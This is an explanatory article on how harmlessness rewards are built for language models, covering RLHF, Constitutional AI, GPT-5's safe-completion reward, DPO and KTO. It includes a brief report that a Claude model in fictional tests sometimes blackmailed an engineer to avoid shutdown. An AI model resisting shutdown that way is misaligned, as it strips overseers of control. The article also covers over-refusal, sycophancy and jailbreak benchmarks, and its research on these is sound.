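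For their final models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the helpfulness of versions from different points in training. The policies improved, but by significantly less than the reward model predicted. Part of the gap arose because the crowdworkers talked to the policies from the first message onwards, whereas the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written.

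Bai and colleagues blamed the unreliable high scores on a lack of data, since the reward model had been trained on few responses as good as those the policy now produced. PPO samples from the current policy, but the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. They therefore retrained both roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then trained a new policy against it.

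A controlled test compared two policies whose reward models were trained on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used about 15,000 from that dataset, 15,000 from responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Their choices also became harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out choices in the original data but only 67% in the weekly data, where both responses tended to be good.

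All of this evidence concerns helpfulness. Bai and colleagues collected no red-team data in the weekly rounds, even though harmlessness was where the policy had moved furthest towards the edge of the reward model's training data. The argument for fresh data should apply at least as strongly to harmlessness, but their experiments did not test this.

### Constitutional AI: harmlessness labels from a model

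In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Anthropic researchers attributed the evasive answers to crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Giving the crowdworkers new instructions would have meant collecting tens of thousands of labels again. The researchers instead replaced the human harmlessness labels with judgments from a language model guided by 16 short principles. People still supplied the helpfulness labels.

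The method starts with supervised training. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt, often harmfully. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. They repeat this with other principles until they have four revisions. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app for it. In the revision, the model calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. This gives PPO some reasoned refusals to reinforce. In the lock example, it would raise the starting probability of R.

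The fine-tuned model then generates two responses to each of 182,831 red-team prompts. A separate feedback model is given the prompt, both responses and a multiple-choice question based on a randomly chosen principle, such as which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to options A and B become the label. The researchers mixed these labels with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before.

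A label of this kind is a probability p instead of a yes-or-no choice, so the loss has two terms. With Δ for the score of response A minus that of response B, it is:

loss = −p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−Δ)

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p. With a label of 0.8 for response A, that happens at a gap of 1.39, while with a hard label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In the paper, probabilities worked much better than hard labels. The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which made it better at identifying the more harmless response but pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. They got the best results by restricting those probabilities to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the loss for any one pair is lowest at a gap of no more than 0.41. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.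 The limit also gives flagrant and marginal cases similar labels, whereas Bai and colleagues had suggested penalizing flagrant cases more heavily.

The resulting models almost never gave evasive answers, and crowdworkers judged them significantly more harmless than models trained with human harmlessness labels. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels' source, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who had labelled the older human data had received no such instruction, so the models trained on that data were judged by a criterion it did not reflect.

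One result shows how much the rules mattered. Late in training, crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of the RLHF model fell, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Yet a separate model, which predicted how harmful people would find a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, rated the RLHF model as less and less harmful on 64 selected red-team prompts. The reward model used in training had learned only the standard by which the RLHF model was becoming safer, not the one the crowdworkers applied.

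AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation either. With too much training, the Constitutional AI models became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most red-team prompts. One policy gave similar reassurance to a user who had asked whether white people are superior to other races. These faults were easier to correct than with human labels, because a model could produce new labels from revised principles without anyone having to recruit and instruct new workers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers, which seemed to help. People still had to choose the principles, and the researchers say they did so in a fairly ad hoc way.

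### What supplies the harmlessness reward now

OpenAI has described a reward that takes written rules further. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the company trained GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The o3 model gave detailed figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request sounded technical, and refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, the reward depends on what the response contains. One reward model scores how well the response follows a written content policy, and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product:

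reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose H scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, S scores 0.1 and 1, and R scores 0.7 and 1, because offering a lawful alternative counts as helping. The rewards are 0 for H, 0.1 for S and 0.7 for R. Serious violations bring the safety score to zero and minor ones only reduce it, so the reward reflects severity, which preference pairs leave out. Zero also has a fixed meaning, so two seriously harmful answers both get zero, whereas a preference pair would mark one of them as preferred. However, if every response the policy samples gets zero, every advantage is zero and PPO-style training has no signal to learn from. OpenAI first runs a supervised stage, which reduces this risk by teaching the model to give partial answers and refusals with alternatives.

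Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The new reward made responses safer on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and kept safety about the same on clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered alternatives instead of just refusing. The main measurements came from AI graders applying the company's own policies, so they are good evidence that the model learned to follow those policies but weaker evidence that other people would call the responses harmless.

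OpenAI changed the policy as well as the reward. The old rules on wrongdoing prohibited advice or instructions, but the test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed, for example. By that standard, V, the vague answer that names lock-picking tools without explaining how to use them, might now count as safe. Editing the policy can thus change which responses earn a reward, even if the labellers' own views stay the same. OpenAI may no longer use the GPT-5 reward, since it credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for making GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, harder to manipulate into harmful answers.

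Human feedback remained central at Anthropic for longer than *Constitutional AI* might suggest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that the vast majority of the data used to train Claude 4, released in 2025, to be helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats. These data did not prepare the model to work as an agent with tools. In tests using fictional scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

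The reward model had a similar weakness. The researchers first tried fine-tuning Claude on examples of good behaviour in such situations. When a language model selected the examples, the rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. When the reward model from RLHF selected them, the result was even worse, which Kutasov and colleagues attributed to its poor ability to identify appropriate behaviour in that setting. The reward model had been trained largely on chats and scored agents' behaviour badly, as one would expect so far from its training data.

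Anthropic now relies more on a written constitution, which is much longer than the 16 principles of 2022. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays "a crucial role" in training. Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards also learn from documents about the constitution, carefully written examples of ethical reasoning, and more varied harmlessness exercises in reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more elaborate instructions to those exercises improved results on the agent tests by a small but significant amount, even though the exercises never required the tools.

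People are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" among the tasks of its crowdworkers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people produced those chats on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. These figures don't show how many of the chats involved judgments of harm, or how much of the harmlessness reward comes from people.

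GPT-5's harmlessness reward came from a model applying written rules. The evidence suggests that recent Claude models' training as a whole used both human preferences and a written constitution, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the reward. In both cases, a learned score can still depart from the intent of the rules. Kutasov and colleagues write that fully aligning a frontier model will still require, among other things, making rewards consistent with the constitution.

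## DPO: the model's own probabilities as the score

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the exact formula for RLHF's target policy also works in reverse. Given a policy and its reference model, one can calculate rewards for which that policy would be the best. DPO uses this to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, with the policy's own probabilities as the score.

### From the optimal policy to the loss

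For a reward r and a penalty strength β, the formula is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the average total reward that a policy π earns on a prompt:

average total reward = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average is highest when π equals π*. In the lock example with a β of 1, Z(x) is 2.48 and its logarithm is 0.91, which is the total reward that R, S and H all reached once PPO had converged.

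DPO starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms gives:

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

Rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute the last term for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is part of both. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

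r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The final step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and applies the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Computing this takes only four numbers for each pair: the log probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model.

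The *implicit reward* of a response is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. For the optimal policy in the lock example, the implicit rewards are 1.09 for R, 0.09 for S and −1.91 for H. Each is 0.91 lower than the original reward of 2, 1 or −1, so the differences between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be turned into the implicit reward of some policy by shifting it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

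An implicit reward of zero means only that a response is as probable as it was before training, so the zero point has nothing to do with safety. At the start of training, the refusal and the lock-picking instructions both have an implicit reward of zero.

### The gradient and a worked pair

With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for one pair is:

gradient = −β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

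Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, under the implicit rewards, of the choice the labeller did *not* make, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly by a wide margin get weights near 1, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin get weights near 0.

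Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one without this weight, could make the model degenerate. A likely reason is that a log probability has no lower bound, and without the weight, training pushes a dispreferred response down just as strongly after the policy has learned to avoid it.

Suppose DPO trains on a single pair, in which R is preferred to H, with β = 1. The table shows how the policy changes as R gains probability.

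| Policy (R, S, H) | Implicit reward of R | Implicit reward of H | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.22 | 0.427 | 0.348 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.92 | 0.148 | 0.138 |
| 0.8, 0.16, 0.04 | 1.39 | −2.53 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so any pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. In the second row, the implicit rewards already rank the pair correctly, although the policy still gives the instructions more often than the refusal. By the third row, the odds of R against H have risen from 0.4 to 2.5 and the weight has fallen to 0.138, so further updates are much smaller. The updates continue because the loss would reach zero only if the gap between the two implicit rewards were infinite. In the last row, S has lost nearly half its probability even though no labeller compared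 it with anything.

### Consequences for harmlessness data

In RLHF, developers can test the reward model's scores on held-out conversations, and retrain it if it scores badly, before it affects the policy. In DPO, each preference pair changes the policy directly, so developers usually can't tell that the policy has learned something bad until they see how the trained model behaves.

DPO also cannot learn from a prompt that has no labelled pair, so standard DPO could not have used most of the prompts in Bai and colleagues' reinforcement learning. It does not sample new responses either, so if training makes a new harmful answer more likely, no pair will lower its probability again. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that offline methods like DPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy to be sure of reaching the best one, while online reinforcement learning needs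 data covering only the best policy's responses.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so if V, the vague lock-picking answer, is preferred to H, DPO pushes V up just as it would push up R. Very different policies can also have the same loss. In the third row of the table, R has a probability of 0.5 and H has 0.2, but a policy with R at 0.05 and H at 0.02 has the same loss. In more complex cases, the preferred response can even become less likely during training.

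A wrong label starts with the same weight as a correct one and gains weight as training proceeds. In the lock example, 5% of labellers prefer H to R. If one of their labels gets into the data, its weight starts at 0.5. When the policy reaches probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.862, more than six times that of a correctly labelled one.

If this pair had a hundred labels, 95 right and 5 wrong, training would stop at an implicit reward gap of 2.94, just as it would for a reward model. But datasets like HH usually have one label per pair. If that label is wrong, only what the policy learns from other prompts limits how far training widens the gap in the wrong direction. A variant called conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong. If that share is set to 5%, training stops widening the gap at 2.94 for every pair, whether or not the label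 is right.

Some apparent errors are disagreements, as with the political speech that the PKU-SafeRLHF guide classes as harmful. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that standard DPO assumes everyone has the same preferences and often skews a model towards the majority's. They describe several corrections, including MinMax-DPO, which picks the policy that minimises the regret of the worst-served group. Applied to harmlessness, this would protect a minority who find a kind of response dangerous, and also a minority who think it absurd to refuse to give that response.

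### What β controls

β is the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF, and in the DPO loss it sets how much the policy must change to express a given preference. Matching a 95% preference for R over H takes an implicit reward gap of 2.94. At a β of 1, the policy has to multiply the odds of R against H by 19. At 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, it has to multiply them by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. A policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would then still have a loss of 0.606 and a weight of 0.454, so training would have hardly begun to ease off.

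Real training runs end long before the odds change that much. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and, unlike PPO's penalty, does not restrain the policy during training. How far a DPO policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

β affects the steps too, because it multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several values of β and a fixed learning rate. On the usual account, the smallest β should have let the policy move furthest. Instead the policy hardly moved at all, because its updates were too weak. The KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at a β of 0.002 but only 0.54 at 0.01, and the peak lay near 0.003.

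The usual β of 0.1 is well above that peak, so lowering β from there would still have let this model move further. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent for this experiment. Most developers use optimisers that adjust the size of each step, which partly hides the effect except at very small values of β.

The DPO loss depends only on β multiplied by the gap in log ratios, so a loss of 0.148 means a gap of 1.83 at a β of 1 and 18.3 at a β of 0.1. Kruzhilov shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differ several-fold. A developer can therefore learn little from the loss about how far each setting has changed the model's refusals, and has to sample responses and judge them.

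### The reference model and data from elsewhere

DPO rewards change from the reference model, so an extremely rare response can become much more likely and still be extremely rare. Suppose another company's model wrote the refusal, R, in a style the developer's model almost never uses, so the reference model gives R a probability of one in a million and the instructions, H, a probability of 0.5. With a β of 1, multiplying the odds of R against H by 6.25 lowers the loss to 0.148, as before. But the policy would still give the instructions 80,000 times as often as the refusal.

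This rarely arises in the procedure Rafailov and colleagues recommend, because the reference model writes both of the responses that people compare. Many developers prefer to reuse a public dataset. If the SFT model that wrote its responses is available, they can use it as the reference model. If it isn't, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use the result as both the reference model and the starting policy. The preferred responses then start with a reasonable probability, and the implicit rewards are measured against a model closer to the one that produced the data.

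This first stage is ordinary SFT, so it trains the model to imitate every preferred response, including the many in HH that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful. Fine-tuning on those responses makes the model more likely to produce harmful text before DPO begins. Developers can remove such responses first if their dataset has safety labels, but HH has none.

### The original experiment on HH

Rafailov and colleagues used this two-stage procedure on HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, most of them from the helpfulness tasks. They started with Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters that had only been trained to predict text. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses and then applied DPO.

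The researchers tested the methods on conversations with a single user message. GPT-4 compared each new response with the one crowdworkers had preferred, and the researchers reported how often GPT-4 chose the new one. Among the methods computationally efficient enough for everyday use, only DPO improved on the crowdworkers' preferred responses. It did as well as or better than a method that needs far more computation because it writes 128 responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward model score.

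People often cite this experiment first as evidence for DPO, but it provides almost no evidence about harmlessness. GPT-4 judged how helpful the responses were, and the paper has no separate measure of harm. A judge looking for helpfulness has no clear reason to favour a refusal over lock-picking instructions, so a model could win more often by complying with more harmful requests. The preferred responses were also easy to beat, at least in the harmlessness data, where many of them are poor. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's for summaries of forum posts, but not for these conversations.

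The comparison with RLHF was also incomplete. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained on HH with PPO, but could not get it to beat the base Pythia model, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

### DPO in recent open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still used DPO in 2025 and 2026, but few of their preference pairs came from people. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two main sources of pairs. In the first, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the dispreferred one, and nobody checked which was better. In the second, GPT-4.1 graded four responses from different models, and the highest-graded and lowest-graded became the pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral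 Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that each source supplied 125,000 pairs and that another 10,000 came from longer conversations.

The method relies on DPO learning from the differences between paired responses. The developers' reasoning model got worse when they fine-tuned it further on the larger Qwen model's responses, but improved when they paired the same kind of response with a much weaker one. The model learned little from pairs of two good responses, so the developers included weak models among those whose responses GPT-4.1 graded.

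About a tenth of the prompts for the Instruct models, which answer without lengthy reasoning, came from safety datasets. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety test scores before and after DPO. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak: refuses disguised harmful requests | 83.5 | 51.5 |
| WildJailbreak: answers similar harmless requests | 86.9 | 99.6 |
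| DoAnythingNow: refuses requests that use a well-known jailbreak | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| HarmBench: responds safely to harmful requests | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| XSTest: tells harmful requests from ones that only look harmful | 93.0 | 95.1 |
| Average of the six safety tests used in development | 92.1 | 88.9 |

DPO nearly eliminated over-refusal on WildJailbreak, but the model also began to comply with almost half of the disguised harmful requests. Most of this decline in safety doesn't show in the average, which also includes the gains on harmless prompts. The training pairs may explain the decline. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the "preferred" responses, refused only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests in the same tests. If it behaved similarly on the training prompts, a safety labeller would have rejected many of those responses, and the report does not describe any filter for them. The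 7-billion-parameter Instruct model changed in the same direction but by less, from 80.9% to 72.5%.

Pairs that contrast a strong model's response with a weak model's can pass on other habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user when it should not, more than doubled during DPO and stayed high afterwards. The rate was lower when the researchers trained only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had graded. Larger models also write longer answers, so Olmo 3's developers removed chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens, to keep the model from learning that longer is better.

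Human preferences can also weaken refusals if the people who gave them weren't judging safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The models had already been trained to refuse harmful requests through SFT. After DPO, their refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points across three sets of harmful prompts, and by 15.5 points on the set with the largest drop. For models trained on safety data near the end of pretraining, the overall drop was smaller, at 6.8 points. Training on general chat preferences after safety training is therefore likely to undo some of it.

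Other developers build pairs specifically for safety and take the refusals from the model itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. At first, Bilibili paired refusals written by people with the SFT model's own answers to unsafe requests. After training on these pairs, the model refused too often and lost some of its other abilities. The human-written refusals were improbable under the SFT model, like the borrowed R in the example above, so training the model towards them changed more than its responses to harmful requests.

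In the second attempt, Li and colleagues instructed the SFT model to refuse and used its refusal as the preferred response. On a question about creating a computer virus, the human refusal was a generic apology, while the model's refusal referred to the specific request and declined to give steps. They report that using the model's refusals avoided both problems, and they trained the final model this way, with a β of 0.1. They don't give refusal rates for either version, and they tested the chat model on writing, knowledge and reasoning but not safety.

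*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, takes both responses in each preference pair from the model. The researchers sampled three answers to each harmful prompt. If the samples included a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the preferred response and the unsafe answer the dispreferred one. Both are therefore responses the model actually gives, and they differ mainly in whether they refuse. The researchers also sampled answers to harmless prompts and had the model write a refusal to each prompt, presumably so that training could favour answering when refusal is wrong.

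*Ministral 3* (2026) goes further with an online version of DPO, which samples new responses throughout training, for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, and a separate reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses those probabilities in place of a yes-or-no label, much as *Constitutional AI* did when training its reward model. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO.

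Online DPO can correct bad responses that first appear during training. Mistral used it against endlessly repetitive answers by automatically marking each one as the loser. The same rule could apply to any response that a safety classifier flags. But online DPO brings back the learned reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, along with that model's errors. The benchmarks in Mistral's report also do not test whether the resulting models are harmless.

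## KTO: single responses labelled good or bad

Many safety records contain no comparison for DPO to learn from. For example, a user may report a dangerous answer, or a moderator may approve a harmless one, without writing an alternative. KTO trains on single responses like these, each labelled "desirable" or "undesirable".

Ethayarajh and colleagues had some evidence that such labels could be enough. They had run an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one. It performed as well as DPO on six of seven models and did worse only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. KTO keeps the good-or-bad signal and takes the shape of its loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky choices.

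### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

Consider a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and costs $100 with 20% probability. It is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh note in *Humanline* (2025). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained such choices by assuming that people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀, such as the money they already have:

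v(z) = (z − z₀)ᵅ for gains

v(z) = −λ × (z₀ − z)ᵅ for losses

In their experiments, the median person had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. A gain of $100 then has a value of 57.5, and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much. This reflects diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar matters less as the outcome moves away from the reference point. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. Because of this loss aversion, losing $100 hurts more than twice as much as gaining $100 pleases. Together the two effects give the gamble a value of 20.1, the same as about $30 for certain.

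The full theory also covers how people distort probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves this out. Ethayarajh and colleagues considered it irrelevant because people never see a language model's full distribution over responses.

### The loss and its reference point

In KTO, the outcome is the change in a response's log probability since training began:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

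This is DPO's implicit reward before multiplication by β. The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which equals the average of r over the policy's own responses. The value of a response depends on its label:

value if desirable = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

value if undesirable = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

The loss for each example is λ_D (if desirable) or λ_U (if undesirable) minus its value. The value increases as a desirable response rises above the reference point or an undesirable one falls below it.

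The logistic function σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which made training numerically unstable. It still gives diminishing sensitivity because it flattens out in both directions, sooner when β is larger. Loss aversion is optional, and the default weights, λ_D = λ_U = 1, leave it out by making the curve symmetrical. The weights depend only on the label, so a desirable response has the weight λ_D even while its probability is falling.

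In the lock example, suppose that labellers mark R (the refusal with reasons) and S (the curt refusal) as desirable and H (the instructions) as undesirable. Training has changed the policy's probabilities for R, S and H from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β and both weights are 1. The KL divergence, and so the reference point, is 0.275.

| Response | Label | r | Value | Gradient weight |
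|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Desirable | 0.916 | 0.655 | 0.226 |
| S | Desirable | 0 | 0.432 | 0.245 |
| H | Undesirable | −0.916 | 0.767 | 0.179 |

All three values started at 0.5. R and H have since moved equally far, but H has the higher value because the reference point has risen, which raises the values of undesirable responses and lowers those of desirable ones. S is as probable as before but now counts as a loss. The last column shows how strongly training pushes on each response. Training pushes S up harder than R, whereas DPO would push S down if the data contained the pair R and S.

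Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point, z₀, discourages crude changes to the policy. If making a desirable response more likely also moves the policy's other responses far from the reference model, z₀ rises too and the value barely improves.

Estimating z₀ accurately would require new samples from the policy at every step, which is slow. The training program instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, so the lock question might be paired with an answer about baking bread. It averages r over these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for the whole batch. Rewards from the correct pairs would be unrepresentative, because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad examples.

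The estimate of z₀ is biased and sometimes unnecessary. If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so they can fix z₀ at zero. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, doing so lowered the score by 4.0 points on grade-school maths problems and by 3.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

### Safety records without pairs

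DPO would raise the probability of V, the vague lock-picking answer, because it was preferred to H, but KTO lowers the probability of both if both are labelled "undesirable". Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a formal version of this difference. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect DPO, but it changes KTO's values if the reference point stays fixed.

KTO could use the yes-or-no labels in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF directly. The advantage over DPO disappears if developers create KTO data by splitting preference pairs, because the preferred response in each pair is then labelled good even if it is harmful. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs in most of their experiments, but they call it naive to assume that the preferred response is good.

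Safety records also tend to be unbalanced, with far more acceptable responses than harmful ones. KTO can correct for this through its weights. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights that satisfy:

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tested an extreme imbalance between desirable and undesirable responses by training Llama-7B on a mixture of preference datasets that included HH. The experiment discarded 90% of the desirable responses, kept all the undesirable ones, and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. GPT-4 compared the model's responses with the examples that SFT would have used, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. By this measure, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

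The result shows that most bad examples do not need a good counterpart. It is weaker evidence about a typical safety log, where bad examples are scarcer than good ones. In the same researchers' other runs, a weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best whichever class was in the minority, but on a different dataset, UltraFeedback, the best ratio was 1:1. None of these tests measured harmlessness separately.

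The researchers also checked whether KTO was benefiting from having two responses to the same prompt in its data. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, using only one response to each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model beat the SFT examples 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so this is better evidence that KTO did about as well as DPO than that it did better.

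Training on single labels can reinforce harmful behaviour that the model rarely shows. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes an earlier online experiment with KTO that sampled one response to each of 160 prompts in every round, then trained on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring responses. A harmful strategy that the model rarely used could become a desirable example if it happened to score well. By contrast, training that compares several responses to the same prompt mostly reinforces what the model already does consistently. With single labels, a thumbs-up from a user who wanted the lock-picking instructions would also mark H as desirable.

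### Wrong labels and rare harms

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of KTO's success to its handling of noisy labels. The gradient for one example is:

gradient = ∓ λ × β × σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here z is r − z₀, and the sign is negative for desirable responses and positive for undesirable ones. The product σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz)) is the gradient weight in the table above. It is largest, at 0.25, when the response is at the reference point, and it approaches zero as the response moves away in either direction. DPO's weight approaches zero only for pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

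| Margin | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on the wrong side | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2 on the wrong side | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 on the right side | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 on the right side | 0.007 | 0.007 |

For DPO, the margin is the gap between the two implicit rewards in a pair. For KTO, it is β times the distance from the reference point.

If someone mislabels H as desirable, its weight at the policy in the lock example is 0.179, the same as with the correct label. A mislabelled DPO pair at that policy has more than six times the weight of a correct one. KTO therefore keeps a moderately wrong label without amplifying it. Only labels that conflict strongly with the rest of the data get almost no weight.

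Some correct labels conflict with the rest of the data too. For example, a dataset might label nearly all detailed chemistry answers desirable, except one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Training on the others makes detailed chemistry answers more likely, and the nerve agent answer may become more likely with them. If its margin reaches 5 on the wrong side, it has less than a thirtieth of its starting weight, and training hardly corrects it. A safe chemistry answer that someone reported by mistake would lose weight in the same way.

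Every example starts at the reference point with a weight of 0.25, so the danger is greatest for harms that appear late in training. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may ignore hard but necessary examples, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. They also suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme ratings. With severity labels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, a developer could do this for the most dangerous examples, though an example with a margin of 5 would need its weight multiplied by about 38 to return to 0.25.

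Another option is to change the loss. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) also learns from single labels, but uses −log σ where KTO uses 1 − σ, so badly misjudged examples keep a large weight. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits BCO with preserving informative gradients across examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made the same substitution within KTO, the maths score fell by 11.0 points and the reasoning score by 9.4. Ignoring the hardest examples apparently helped on those tasks, perhaps because many of them were noise. This may not hold for safety data, where one unusual example may describe the worst harm.

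### When labellers contradict one another

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a theorem about disagreement. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b. A share p of labellers, more than half, prefers a, and the rest prefer b. The best policy under DPO's loss nevertheless makes b more likely than a if:

p^(1/β) × π_ref(a | x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(b | x)

A KTO update always raises the probability of *a* relative to *b* if λ_D equals λ_U and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

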